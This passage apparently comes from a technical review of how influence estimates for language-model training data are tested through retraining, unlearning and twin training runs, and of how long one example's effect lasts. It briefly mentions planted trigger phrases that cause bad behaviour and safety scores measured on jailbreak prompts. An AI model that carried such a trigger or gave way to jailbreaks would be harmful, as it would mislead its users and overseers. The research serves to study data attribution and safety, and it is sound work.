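An influence estimate predicts how changing the training data would change the model. The most direct way to check it is to change the data, retrain and compare the result with the prediction. Researchers nearly always change a group of examples at once, because variation between random seeds usually hides the effect of a single example. Changing a group also reveals the joint effect of near-copies, which single removals miss.

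### Two copies of one text

Suppose a model stores one fact in a single weight *w*. The model doesn't know the fact when *w* is 0 and knows it perfectly when *w* is 1. Each copy of a text that states the fact adds (*w* − 1)² to the training loss, and a penalty of 0.1*w*² pulls the weight back towards 0. With *k* copies, the total is lowest when *w* is *k*/(*k* + 0.1), which is 0.952 for two copies, 0.909 for one and 0 for none.

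Removing either copy alone lowers the weight by 0.043, but removing both lowers it by 0.952, 11 times the sum of the two separate effects. The influence function underestimates the joint effect even more, predicting a fall of 0.023 for each copy and 0.045 for the pair. Any ranking based on single removals would put both copies near the bottom, although they are the model's only source for the fact.

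Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a language model with 1.3 billion weights in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. Their fine-tuning data held 1,000 unique questions with answers, plus 100 that each appeared in five versions, four of which had one random token of the answer replaced. The researchers trained 1,000 models on random halves of these 1,500 records and compared the models that had seen a given record with those that had not.

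Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers of near-copied records much more closely, with an average text-overlap score of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records. Each near-copy was missing from half of the training sets, so all four of a record's near-copies were missing about one time in sixteen. Removing a single version from the full dataset, with all four near-copies present, would probably have had an even smaller effect on the loss.

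Meeus and colleagues suggest computing the ratio of the largest influence to the second largest. This ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-copies. In a set of 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they found one whose influence on itself was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual group test is the linear datamodeling score, which Quirke and colleagues used to compare EK-FAC with MAGIC. It takes four steps:

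1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each subset.
2. Measure each model's output on the query, such as its loss.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs, and average it over the queries.

Suppose there are four training examples, and an attribution method estimates that A lowers the query's loss by 0.5, B by 0.3, C by 0.1 and D by nothing. Training on every possible pair gives these results:

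| Training subset | Predicted drop in loss | Measured drop in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four of the six subsets are one place out of order, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89, which is excellent for this field. But the measurements show that D lowers the loss by 0.1 and C has no effect, so the method wrongly attributes D's entire effect to C. A high score mostly means that the method is right about the examples, or kinds of example, that account for most of the variation between subsets.

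A method can also score higher by misestimating leave-one-out effects. In the model with two copies of a text, adding a copy raises the weight by 0.909 if the other copy is absent and by 0.043 if it is present. The average increase over random halves of the data is 0.476. A method that estimates each copy's effect as 0.476 will predict the results for these subsets well, but removing either copy from the full dataset lowers the weight by only 0.043, about one-eleventh of that estimate.

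If a training example has ten copies, a random half of the data leaves out all of them only about once in a thousand draws. If it has five hundred, this practically never happens. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about what would happen if a widely repeated fact disappeared from the corpus.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that the linear datamodeling score still takes hundreds of training runs, too many for larger models. In their benchmark's simpler test, they remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and check whether a particular behavior has changed.

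In one test, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in a set of 5,473 short factual examples and fine-tuned models on it. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each with a fixed wrong one, such as "Canada", in half of the relevant examples. A model trained on the claim that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada might then answer that Pietro Ferrero died there. They kept the questions that a model answered with the planted error in all five attempts, removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer, and retrained. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the planted error.

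| How the removed examples were chosen | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal states | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

Gradient cosine did best or nearly best on every model. It is much less clear how much of the drop came from the removed examples, because the comparison has no row for removing random examples or nothing at all. Jiao and colleagues chose questions on which the original model always gave the planted wrong answer, so a newly trained model would probably have got some of them right even with nothing removed. The data also contained roughly 60 altered examples per answer, so removing ten left most of them in place.

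They ran a similar test on ordinary facts from the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. For the 8-billion-weight model, BM25 ranked 87% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, and LESS only 4%. After retraining without the top ten examples, the model answered correctly 39% of the time when BM25 had chosen them and 29% when LESS had. As in the tail-patch tests, the method that found less of the supporting text was better at finding text that affected the answer.

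Their safety test shows how noisy a single retraining can be. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations and 97 unsafe ones, Llama 3.1 8B gave fully harmful answers to 40.7% of one set of prompts. Without the unsafe conversations, it did so for 32.0%. Removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest lowered the figure to 22.7%. Leaving out 30 examples should not make a model safer than leaving out all 97 unsafe ones, so much of that improvement is probably chance. On another set of prompts, removing the 30 examples with the most similar internal states raised the figure from 60.0% to 74.0%. The reported figures average five rounds of answers from each retrained model, so they don't reduce the variation between training runs.

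Dai and colleagues controlled for much more in their grammar experiment. Each retrained model started from the same weights as the original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. They also computed influence on one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another, so good results could not come merely from fitting the test pairs.

Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than it did after removing matched random sentences. This extra loss tended to be largest for the patterns that the models had learned worst. On two of these, the original models scored 55% and 31%, where guessing gives 50%, so the removal may have disturbed responses specific to the test's sentence templates more than any knowledge of grammar. That explanation doesn't fit pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", on which the models originally scored 82%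 and then lost 42 points more than they did after random removal, so good accuracy on a benchmark can evidently depend on 2.5% of the corpus.

Checking the estimates took far more computation than making them. Dai and colleagues used about 190 GPU-hours to compute the influence scores and 5,700 hours, on faster processors, to train the models for the check, even though each model had only 67 million weights. They caution that their result doesn't show the scores predict the size of an effect, and that scoring sentences separately may miss the influence of a group of redundant sentences.

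### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removal is only one way to change an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared several changes to the same examples. The paper studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The query was a set of 300 such questions, each paired with a short refusal. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 instruction examples by their influence on those refusals, then selected the top and bottom 1,600. The top group should encourage abstention, and the bottom group should discourage it.

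Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned four models again from the same starting point and with the same data order. In some runs they deleted a group, and in others they doubled its weight in the loss. In the rest they kept the questions but replaced the answers with stock refusals or with stock compliance such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Deleting or doubling examples comes closest to the change an influence function estimates, but neither worked reliably. The effects fluctuated during training, were often no larger than the effects of the same change to random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or groups of 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent pattern.

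Rewriting had much clearer effects. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions when the rewritten answers were refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top group rewritten | Bottom group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
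| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In the models other than Gemma, rewriting the top group often caused a large rise early in training that then shrank, while the effect of rewriting the bottom group tended to build slowly and was still growing at later checkpoints. An experimenter who tested only an early checkpoint of these models could have reached the opposite conclusion about which group mattered more.

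Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an example's answer doesn't test its influence estimate, because the new answer gives the example a new gradient. A refusal attached to an unanswerable question should teach abstention whether or not the original answer had any influence. The experiment does show that the ranking is useful for choosing which answers to replace with refusals. Replacing answers in the top-ranked examples worked better than replacing them in the examples whose internal states most strongly signaled that a question was unanswerable, perhaps because many of those already had refusals as answers.

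The selection mattered less in parts of a follow-up on harmful requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, replacing the answers in the top group with compliant ones lowered OLMo2-7B's safety score from 0.79 to 0.33, while doing the same to a random group lowered it to 0.35. Deleting either group left the score at 0.78.

Dai and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each used EK-FAC to choose about 2.5% of the data to remove, but removal worked only for Dai and colleagues. A likely reason is that they trained from scratch, so the corpus was the only possible source of the grammar. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and those models may have learned much the same thing from the other 62,400 examples as they would have from the deleted ones. Neither study tested this explanation.

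### Unlearning instead of retraining

A test that takes less compute starts from the finished model and tries to undo the training on some of the data. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, do this with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on a training dataset. Their method, UnTrac, estimates that dataset's influence by the resulting rise in the loss on the query.

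This assumes that training backwards from the final weights produces roughly the model that would have existed without the data. For example, the model that fits one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a best fit of 4, or 2 without the 10. One step of gradient ascent on the 10, with a learning rate of one sixth, moves the number from 4 to exactly 2, but a second step moves it to −0.67. The procedure has no rule for when to stop, so the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

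Isonuma and Titov compared UnTrac's estimates with the results of retraining, using a 3-billion-parameter model and four small datasets. The query asked which number follows a given one, with the answer in digits. Two datasets taught the same task, one with answers in digits and one in words, and the other two taught the model to count the letters in a word. Retraining without each dataset in turn showed that the task mattered more than the format. UnTrac also ranked both same-task datasets above the others, whereas one version of the influence function ranked the letter-counting datasets first. But UnTrac did not rank all four correctly, and four datasets are too few to say much about accuracy.

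They also define removal differently from usual. When they left out a dataset, they trained for the same number of steps on the remaining data, so that large datasets would not seem influential just because removing them shortened the run. The comparison is therefore with a model trained on other data in place of the removed dataset.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to check attribution for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They sorted 5.68 million pretraining documents into 576 bins by topic and format, and averaged TrackStar scores within each bin because single-document scores were too noisy to interpret. For each benchmark, they unlearned text from the bins with high influence on it and compared the damage with that from unlearning random text on the same topics, using 72 matched pairs.

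On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, unlearning the high-influence text lowered accuracy by 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning the random text did. The difference was 0.20 points on science and technology questions and 0.17 on social science questions, neither clearly above zero. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning, unlearning the random text lowered accuracy slightly more. The attribution therefore passed a causal test on one of the four benchmarks. In August 2026, Matlin and colleagues added that targeted unlearning also had selective effects on two other open models, although the regions that mattered differed across models and corpora.

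Unlearning is weaker evidence than retraining even when it works. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, by several of the same researchers, notes that unlearning can leave gaps in related knowledge, and that a model can recover suppressed behavior after training on independent facts. A drop in accuracy may therefore reflect damage to related knowledge, and a model that seems to have lost an ability may only be suppressing it.

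### Exchanging the query and the training text

Unlearning each training text separately would take far too long for a large corpus. A faster method is to unlearn the query once and check which training texts the model predicts worse. This relies on a symmetry in the influence formula. Swapping the query and the example doesn't change the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example gradient, so a small step on either should affect the other equally.

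Berdoz and colleagues rely on this symmetry when they adjust a model towards and away from its own output. They rank training texts by the absolute difference in loss, so the ranking does not show whether a text made the output more or less likely. The symmetry holds only for small steps, and they take ten in each direction.

Berdoz and colleagues tested their rankings by retraining a GPT-2-type model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training passages. This raised the loss on the generated text more than removing the passages ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko did. They tested only four generated texts, so the result is encouraging at best. Their method also needs two passes over the whole corpus for each new query.

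### Small models and shared training runs

Another way to reduce computation is to rank the data with a small model and use the ranking for a large one. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. Luo and colleagues tested this directly when training their three larger models, by rewriting the examples ranked most influential using OLMo2-1B. The effects varied in size but were generally well above those of random rewriting.

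The rankings agreed only in part. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top groups and 49.5% of their bottom groups, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Gemma's bottom group even included 15.2% of the examples in OLMo2-1B's top group. A small model may therefore be good enough for choosing a group of examples, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular example helped or hurt a different model. Anthropic also found that the most influential texts change in kind as models grow, which is another reason for caution.

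To save computation, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the tokens for the experiments. The experiments included planting invented facts, test questions with their answers, and trigger phrases that cause bad behavior. They compared the model with an existing OLMo model trained the same way without the changes. They reproduced the main results of five earlier studies that had each used separate training runs. For example, planting test questions four times raised accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and planting them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

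The design assumes that the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions by continuing the training of existing checkpoints, and found them negligible for their ten experiments. Independence is plausible for invented facts and trigger phrases, which have little in common, but not for near-copies, whose effects depend on each other almost completely. The approach also applies only to text that the experimenter plants, so it can't reveal where an existing ability came from. But it can produce models in which the source of some behavior is known, which researchers could use to test attribution methods.

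### From a ranking to a better dataset

Developers need to know whether attribution leads to better training data than methods that need less computation. Jiao and colleagues compared ways of choosing data for a short final stage of pretraining a 1-billion-weight model. Random data gave an average benchmark score of 49.8%. Gradient similarity raised it to 50.3%, but took 11 times as much computation. BM25 did equally well with almost no extra computation, and a simple classifier of educational quality reached 50.6%. When they used gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, the model scored below the average for randomly chosen data on all three target benchmarks.

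*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* is a position paper without new experiments, but it discusses a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but also raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

The ranking had mixed up toxic passages with ordinary function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and, during pretraining, penalized only the most suspect 2% of tokens and their immediate neighbors. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency, in models of up to 1 billion weights. Removing whole documents had therefore failed partly because the harmful material was in small parts of them.

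*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* concludes that attribution is most useful when it reveals a property of good or bad data that developers can then look for in new text without computing influence again. It proposes testing such properties on a new corpus against simpler selection methods, with the compute used for attribution counted in the budget. The toxicity study doesn't settle that comparison, because its tests on larger models reused the same slice of web text. It is also unknown whether a low-compute classifier of toxic tokens would have done as well.

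## How much of an example's effect survives later training

If an example makes no difference to the finished model, it may never have had much effect, or later training may have undone a large effect. To find out which, researchers have to compare successive checkpoints from a run that included the example with those from an otherwise identical run that did not. Two groups published such measurements in 2026. Before that, researchers had mostly tested whether an outsider could still detect that a model had seen a text much earlier in training.

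### Planted sequences and leaked test questions

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted one batch of random-token sequences, with up to 100 copies of each, while training a language model with 110 million weights. They measured memorization with a score called exposure, which ranks each inserted sequence's loss among those of many possible alternatives. Exposure is 10 if the sequence has the lowest loss of 1,024 candidates and 1 if it ranks in the middle. It rose to about 2 and fell back to 1, the chance level, within 10,000 steps. In image and speech models, memorization took longer to fade for examples with more copies.

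Whether a model has forgotten an example also depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows the exact order of the batches can repeat the training run with and without an example and check which result matches the model. On a small classifier of clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues used this method to tell whether an example had been in the training data with 97% accuracy, dozens of passes after the model had last seen it. The example still affected the weights, but an observer who didn't know the data order could not distinguish its effect from the effects of that order. Twin runs share the same order, so they can reveal effects that such an observer would miss.

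Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens of a 124-million-parameter model. The model at first answered these questions far better than similar ones it had not seen, but this advantage disappeared after another 12.5 billion tokens of new text. When the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage in loss shrank but leveled off above zero, so complete forgetting seems to require new text. In the larger OLMo-7B, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 training steps.

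Bordt and colleagues also studied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. In their experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. They therefore estimated that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, although they note that early data can still affect a model by changing the course of later training.

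### One changed row in GPT-2

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of changing one row of one batch. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. The versions differed only in one of the 256 rows at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak.

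In one version, the row contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. In another, it contained an equally long passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly played on their records. The third version had random characters in the same place, and the fourth kept the original row. For each seed, the four runs had identical weights up to step 199, which Speck and Shepard confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

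All three altered rows had the same text around the passage, so Speck and Shepard compared the altered runs with each other. On the Harrington passage, for example, they compared models trained on it with models trained on the Nicol passage instead. This excludes anything both sets of models learned, such as the surrounding text. The table gives the advantage, in nats per token, of the models that had seen each passage.

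| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end of training | Smallest effect detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.009 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

An advantage of 0.039 nats per token means the model gives the passage's tokens about 4% more probability on average. After 50 steps, the advantage appeared for both passages with all eight seeds. At the end, Speck and Shepard detected no difference for either passage.

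The last column gives the size an effect would need for the test to detect it 80% of the time. For the Harrington passage, the test would very probably have detected the original effect of 0.039 if it had persisted, so the effect must have shrunk. For the Nicol passage, the test could easily have missed an effect as large as the original 0.044. The reported figures imply 95% confidence intervals for the final effects of roughly −0.01 to 0.03 for Harrington and −0.07 to 0.05 for Nicol. The models may have lost both passages completely, as the title suggests, but the data are also compatible with final effects a fifth as large as the originals.

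Comparing each altered run with the unaltered twin would have been misleading. The largest such difference at the end of training was 0.052 nats, for a passage that the altered models had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by the altered runs. They had not planned any of these measurements in advance. Their preregistered test detected no difference between finished models whose training data included the passage's subject and those whose data did not.

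### Weights that stay apart

The changed row had a lasting effect on the weights. Fifty steps after the change, the straight-line distance between the weights of the Harrington models and those of their twins averaged 1.4. This average grew to 220 by step 5,049 and 237 by the end. Averaged over all three altered versions, the final distance was 44% of the distance between two unaltered models with different seeds.

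That percentage is a lower bound, because the distance between models trained from different seeds is inflated. Two networks can make the same predictions with their internal units in a different order, which puts their weights far apart. An altered model and its twin start from the same weights, so this hardly affects the distance between them.

The altered models and their twins were much closer in behavior. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two finished models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' own losses. The rise was 0.15 nats for an altered model and its twin, 3% of the 4.93 nats for two models with different seeds.

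The distance between the weights is also a poor measure of retention. It hardly depended on what the models had read, staying within 2% of the same value for the Harrington passage, the Nicol passage and the random characters at every checkpoint. During the GPT-2 runs, it grew while the advantage on the Harrington passage shrank. Schioppa and colleagues had likewise found that runs drift apart after a small change in the data.

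### Thousands of coin flips in one run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, could detect much smaller effects because they inserted thousands of documents into one run. They used OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute for AI's 1-billion-weight model. The institute had pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The institute had released the checkpoints and data order, so its run could serve as the twin.

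Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and how well the model predicted them before mid-training. Most were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages or StackExchange posts. For each pair, they flipped a coin to choose which document to insert. They then repeated mid-training with the same data in the same order, except that the inserted documents replaced 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks.

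A document's gain is its log-likelihood per token under the new model minus its log-likelihood per token under the twin. The effect of exposure is the average over pairs of

(gain of the inserted document) − (gain of its held-out partner).

The main result comes from 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once and a search of the released pretraining and mid-training data had found no earlier overlap of 40 words or more. One exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), or about 2% more probability per token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

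The effect is clear on average but hard to detect in a single document. Its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309 nats, larger than its mean. Even when each document is compared with its exact twin, a test that wrongly flags 1% of held-out documents catches only 3.8% of inserted ones. Testing 13 matched pairs together gives an 80% chance of detecting the exposure.

### Why early and late documents end up nearly equal

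In the finished model, documents seen early in the stage had nearly as much effect as those seen late. Over the first 90% of the run, the effect rose by 0.00036 nats for every thousand updates later that a document appeared. Someone looking only at the finished model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

Banaei and colleagues measured every document's effect at 24 checkpoints in each run, about a thousand updates apart. The effect was close to zero until the model trained on the document, then jumped and declined.

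| When the model saw the document | Peak effect (nats per token) | Retention at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The early documents had a higher peak effect because the learning rate was higher when they appeared, but much more training followed them. These two differences nearly cancelled, and they cancel exactly in the one-number model with a 1/*t* schedule. With a different learning-rate schedule, early and late documents might not end up with equal effects.

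Across the whole run, the model retained 68% of a document's peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. True retention was probably lower, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after the document and the actual peak was higher than the measured one.

Weight decay can explain little of this decline. At the run's published settings, it would leave more than 90% of an early update in place at the end of training. Most of the forgetting must therefore have come from updates on later text.

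### Repetition and post-training

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers more than once.

| Exposures | Effect at the end (nats per token) | Effect per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. In the earlier example of a fact stored in a single weight, by contrast, a second copy of the text added very little because the first had taught the model nearly everything. Here the model was still far from predicting the papers perfectly, even after 32 exposures. The estimates for repeated papers are less precise because they rest on about 100 pairs for each number of exposures, except for 32 exposures, which has only 40 pairs.

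Spacing the copies out made little difference. Four copies had an effect of 0.0757 when they all fell within 1% of the run, and 0.0802 when they were spread across it. Bordt and colleagues had found that benchmark questions spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect on accuracy, but they trained smaller models from scratch.

Most of the average effect also survived post-training. Following the institute's full recipe, Banaei and colleagues fine-tuned both the new model and its twin on instructions, then on preferences between answers, and finally trained them with reinforcement learning on math problems and instruction following. The effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after the instruction stage, rose to 0.0199 after the preference stage, and was 0.0196, or 89% of the original, at the checkpoint that corresponds to the released chat model.

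The preference stage probably amplified likelihood differences in general, since the standard deviation across pairs grew even more than the mean. The rise in that stage therefore doesn't show that the model recovered forgotten text. Post-training also changed which documents showed the strongest effect. The correlation between a pair's effect before post-training and at that checkpoint was only 0.32, so an average retention of 89% doesn't mean that the model kept 89% of what it had learned from each document.

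### Papers the model never saw

Banaei and colleagues also found gains on held-out arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on. These papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, more than the 0.0232 that one exposure added to an inserted paper. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total relative to the twin, and nearly two thirds of that gain would have occurred without inserting that paper.

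The other arXiv papers probably caused the gain. They made up 90% of the inserted tokens, so the new model trained on much more of this kind of text than the twin did. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained only 0.0107 and unseen StackExchange posts 0.0066. The gains didn't follow the amount of inserted text exactly, and the two runs also used different numbers of processors and slightly different software. But two of the institute's own runs with different seeds differed by an average of just 0.0001 on text that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, so seed variation cannot explain the gain.

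Without the held-out partners, Banaei and colleagues would have overestimated the effect of exposure by about a factor of two. Using more documents does not remove this error. When they compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test falsely detected training on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. The held-out events in the FictionalQA experiments served the same purpose as the held-out partners.

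The part of the effect specific to a particular paper depended partly on the exact form of its text. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX, the markup language used to write them, and then measured the likelihood of the same papers as text extracted from PDF files. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the LaTeX text, with a wide confidence interval of 10% to 53%.

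### Comparing the two twin-run studies

The two results are probably compatible, although one study detected no remaining effect and the other found a clear one. 21% of the early OLMo peak is only about 0.018 nats per token. The smallest effects that Speck and Shepard could reliably detect at the end of training were 0.025 and 0.079, so they would probably have missed an effect of 0.018.

If GPT-2 had also retained 21% of the effect measured after 50 steps, the final effects would have been about 0.008 and 0.009 nats. Reliably detecting the 0.008-nat effect would have taken more than 50 seeds instead of eight, and the 0.009-nat effect more than 400.

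The studies also differ in ways that make it risky to apply the OLMo retention rate to GPT-2.

| | Speck and Shepard | Banaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million weights | 1 billion weights |
| Training before the stage or change | 200 steps | 4 trillion tokens |
| Learning rate at an early exposure | 0.0006 | about 0.00007 |
| Change to the data | One row of one batch | 24,081 chunks throughout the run |
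| First measurement after exposure | 50 steps | 495 steps on average |
| Later training | 2.4 billion tokens | Up to 50 billion tokens |
| Basis of the estimate | Two passages, eight seeds | 4,832 pairs, one seed |

The GPT-2 models had barely begun to learn English when they were trained on the passages, whereas OLMo had already learned a great deal. Bordt and colleagues note evidence that models forget text sooner if they see it before they have learned useful internal representations. The GPT-2 learning rate was also much higher, both during the exposure and afterwards. Retention could therefore have been lower in GPT-2, but eight seeds are too few to tell whether it was.

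Banaei and colleagues changed thousands of documents together and estimated an average effect within that altered run, so they didn't isolate the effect of one document either. A document may have a somewhat different effect when it is the only change. Neither study covers a full pretraining run on trillions of tokens.

### Traces of the training order

Full pretraining runs leave traces of the order in which a model saw its data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used these traces to test whether one model derives from another. They correlated each text's position in the original model's training order with the likelihood that the suspected derivative assigns to it. If developers shuffled the data, an unrelated model's likelihoods should not correlate with that order.

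Models gave higher likelihoods to texts they had seen later in training. The correlations between likelihood and training order were tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect them by using many texts. The strength of the evidence is roughly proportional to the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. For a correlation of 0.01, this product is 1 with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, and 10 with a million texts, which is overwhelming evidence.

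Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. They could still detect the first pass's data order in an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens, and in a later version that had trained on another 2.3 trillion.

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) compares a model's average loss on batches from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of its training run. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000 and increased with each earlier batch. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen. So 75,000 steps after training on the earliest batch, the model still predicted it slightly better than unseen text. A model trained on the same data in a different order showed no such pattern.

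Potts also examines a single exposure in OLMo-2 7B. The loss on the inserted text fell from 2.74 to 2.48 nats within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps. The delay before the lowest point may come from the optimizer, which spreads each gradient over several updates. This rapid early change supports the view that checkpoints hundreds of steps apart miss the peak effect.

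The order test's results are compatible with the nearly equal final effects of early and late documents in OLMo's mid-training, because those effects did rise slightly with later placement. The slope and the spread between pairs give an estimated correlation of about 0.07, within the range that Kuditipudi and colleagues found. The order test can detect such a weak trend, but it doesn't measure how much of any text's peak effect remains.

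### What later updates overwrite

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies how later updates affect text that a model can recite. It counts a sequence as memorized if the finished model can reproduce its next 32 tokens exactly from the first 32. For Pythia models of several sizes, it compares memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer, and with sequences the model had not memorized.

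Their method divides each training update into parts, such as the contribution of one text or of weight decay. The change in a sequence's loss from one part is

−(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment),

where alignment is the cosine between the update and the direction that lowers the sequence's loss. The minus sign means that positive alignment lowers the loss. With a sensitivity of 2, an update of size 0.01 and an alignment of −0.1, for example, the loss rises by 0.002.

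Memorized sequences were strongly aligned with the updates produced by training on them, so training on one was especially effective at improving the model's prediction of it. In Pythia-1B, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized sequences and 0.18 for other sequences.

From step 256 onwards, updates from other training text increasingly worked against the frequent memorized sequences, mainly in the network's lower layers. Weight decay also worked against them. For rare memorized sequences, the alignment with updates from other text stayed close to zero on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences need repetition because later training keeps overwriting them, while rare ones can survive without being repeated.

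This explanation is plausible for the sequences they studied, but each group had only 32. They also simulated one update at each saved checkpoint rather than decomposing the original updates. The simulations used text from near the end of the training data and left out the optimizer's running average of past gradients.

The lack of a twin also makes their results hard to compare with retention. Suppose the loss on a text is 2.90 in a run that has just included it and 2.98 in the twin. If later training lowers these losses to 2.70 and 2.72, the effect of the exposure has fallen from 0.08 to 0.02, even though the model now predicts the text better. Alignment with later updates would show the improvement but not the decline in the exposure's effect. A rare sequence can therefore appear safe from overwriting in this analysis even if the model has lost most of what it gained from seeing it.

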